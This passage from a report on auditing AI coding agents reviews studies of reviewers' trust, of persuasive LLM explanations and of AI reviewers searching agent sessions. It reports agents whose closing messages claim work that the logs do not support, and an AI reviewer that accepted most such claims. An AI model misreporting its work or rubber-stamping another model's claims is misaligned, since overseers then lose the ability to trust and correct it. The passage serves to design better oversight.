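When asked what most often convinces them to approve a change, 55.2% of the same reviewers chose their own reasoning through the critical cases for AI work, compared with 28.5% for human work. Only 8.8% chose an explanation from the person who had prompted the AI or from the pull request. They also ranked running the code higher for AI work than for human work, and reading the description for its intent lower. These answers are self-reported. If they are accurate, reviewers miss having a person's intent to rely on but don't accept generated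 text as a substitute. That is a reasonable response to descriptions written by agents. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) notes that assistants often explain what their code does without explaining why it suits the project or which alternatives they considered.

### Experiments with and without explanations

The clearest comparison comes from outside software. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people hard mathematics and science problems along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Five groups of 25 each saw a different kind of explanation and judged whether the answers were correct.

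| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In their data, one-sided arguments did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the full reasoning raised acceptance only of right answers. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance.

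Participants also rated the one-sided argument, which a different model had written afterwards, as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases. They rated the actual reasoning, which the AI had produced while working, as helpful in only 56.5%. This result is more worrying for audits, because an invented decision record could mislead an auditor in the same way.

Trust in an output can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who saw flawed reasoning trusted it mainly when they agreed with the conclusion, and they tended to find fewer errors when they trusted it more. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues gave 34 participants real code changes with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each one. Participants trusted the AI most when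 its review comments included detailed explanations, but followed its recommendation most often, 89.22% of the time, when they saw only the comments. The detailed explanations may have led participants to question the recommendations more, though agreement with the AI doesn't show whether a decision was right.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest to testing an intent record. They designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people judged finished work with this display and with an ordinary trace of the agent's steps. They judged 37 of 48 results correctly with the display and 35 of 48 with the trace. When they correctly rejected a wrong result, they took an average of 230 seconds with the display and 271 with the trace. But when they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident with the display,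 averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

A likely reason is that the display repeated the agent's mistakes. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green check mark beside that requirement. In an earlier trial by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A record of the payment work could mislead an auditor in the same way if the agent had wrongly ticked "failed payments handled".

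None of these experiments compared reviewers who had the original human instructions and reasons with reviewers who did not. They mostly tested text that a model had generated about its own or another model's work. According to earlier research summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. An auditor can check "The provider allows three attempts" if it links to the provider's terms from January, but "This follows good practice" gives the auditor no source to check.

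### What people should read and what an AI can search

An auditor can't read hundreds of sessions closely, so an AI reviewer will often have to search them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models do this. The tests included 100 real coding sessions, averaging about 54,000 tokens, in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The models saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision and cite the evidence.

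The best models found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 55% of the sessions. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest. The researchers wrote a program that groups each request with the actions and replies that followed it, and keeps a pointer to the original text. With this program, the best result rose to 61%. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and newer ones may do better. However, an AI reviewer that reports no questionable decisions may have missed them.

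In another test, Sun, Yan and colleagues removed requirements from a spec and asked the models to identify important behaviours in the code that the spec no longer covered. Dropping a payment after the third failure would be an example. On a scale where 1 means finding every omission without false alarms, the best model scored 0.49, or 0.56 with the grouping program. This is good enough to produce a list of questions for the developer, but not to certify that a spec has no gaps.

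It is sensible to have the AI find material and the auditor judge it. The AI can search every session for messages about failed payments, list each change to the disputed lines, and flag versions without approval. For each item, it should return the exact passage and its location. The auditor should personally read the original request, the limits people set, the disputed code, the approval and what the approver saw, and every passage quoted in the verdict. In the payment case, this might come to a few pages.

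### When one model writes the work, the record and the review

In AuditCoder's main audit, one model planned the program's parts, wrote their contracts and code, and judged whether each part met its contract. The finished program then went through ordinary tests, but the contract, code and judgment could still all reflect the same misunderstanding. The same problem can arise when an agent writes its own spec and tests.

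A separate AI reviewer can also be too generous. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check claims in agents' closing messages against the log when simple matching rules were inconclusive. They then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the log did not support, and had rejected only seven of the 36 that it did support. Most of the sessions came from Claude Code, but the experiment doesn't show whether another company's model would have been stricter. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from Haiku's verdicts on whether claims were true.

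Using a different model for the review is still worthwhile because it may not share all of the first model's misunderstandings, but the first model's account will mislead it too if it reads nothing else. It should receive the developer's original messages, the dated spec and the tool log, without the agent's closing message or decision record. The auditor can ask it for the strongest cases for and against the code. If the case against the code is that customers could lose payments without notice, the auditor can run a payment that fails three times and check whether anyone receives a message.
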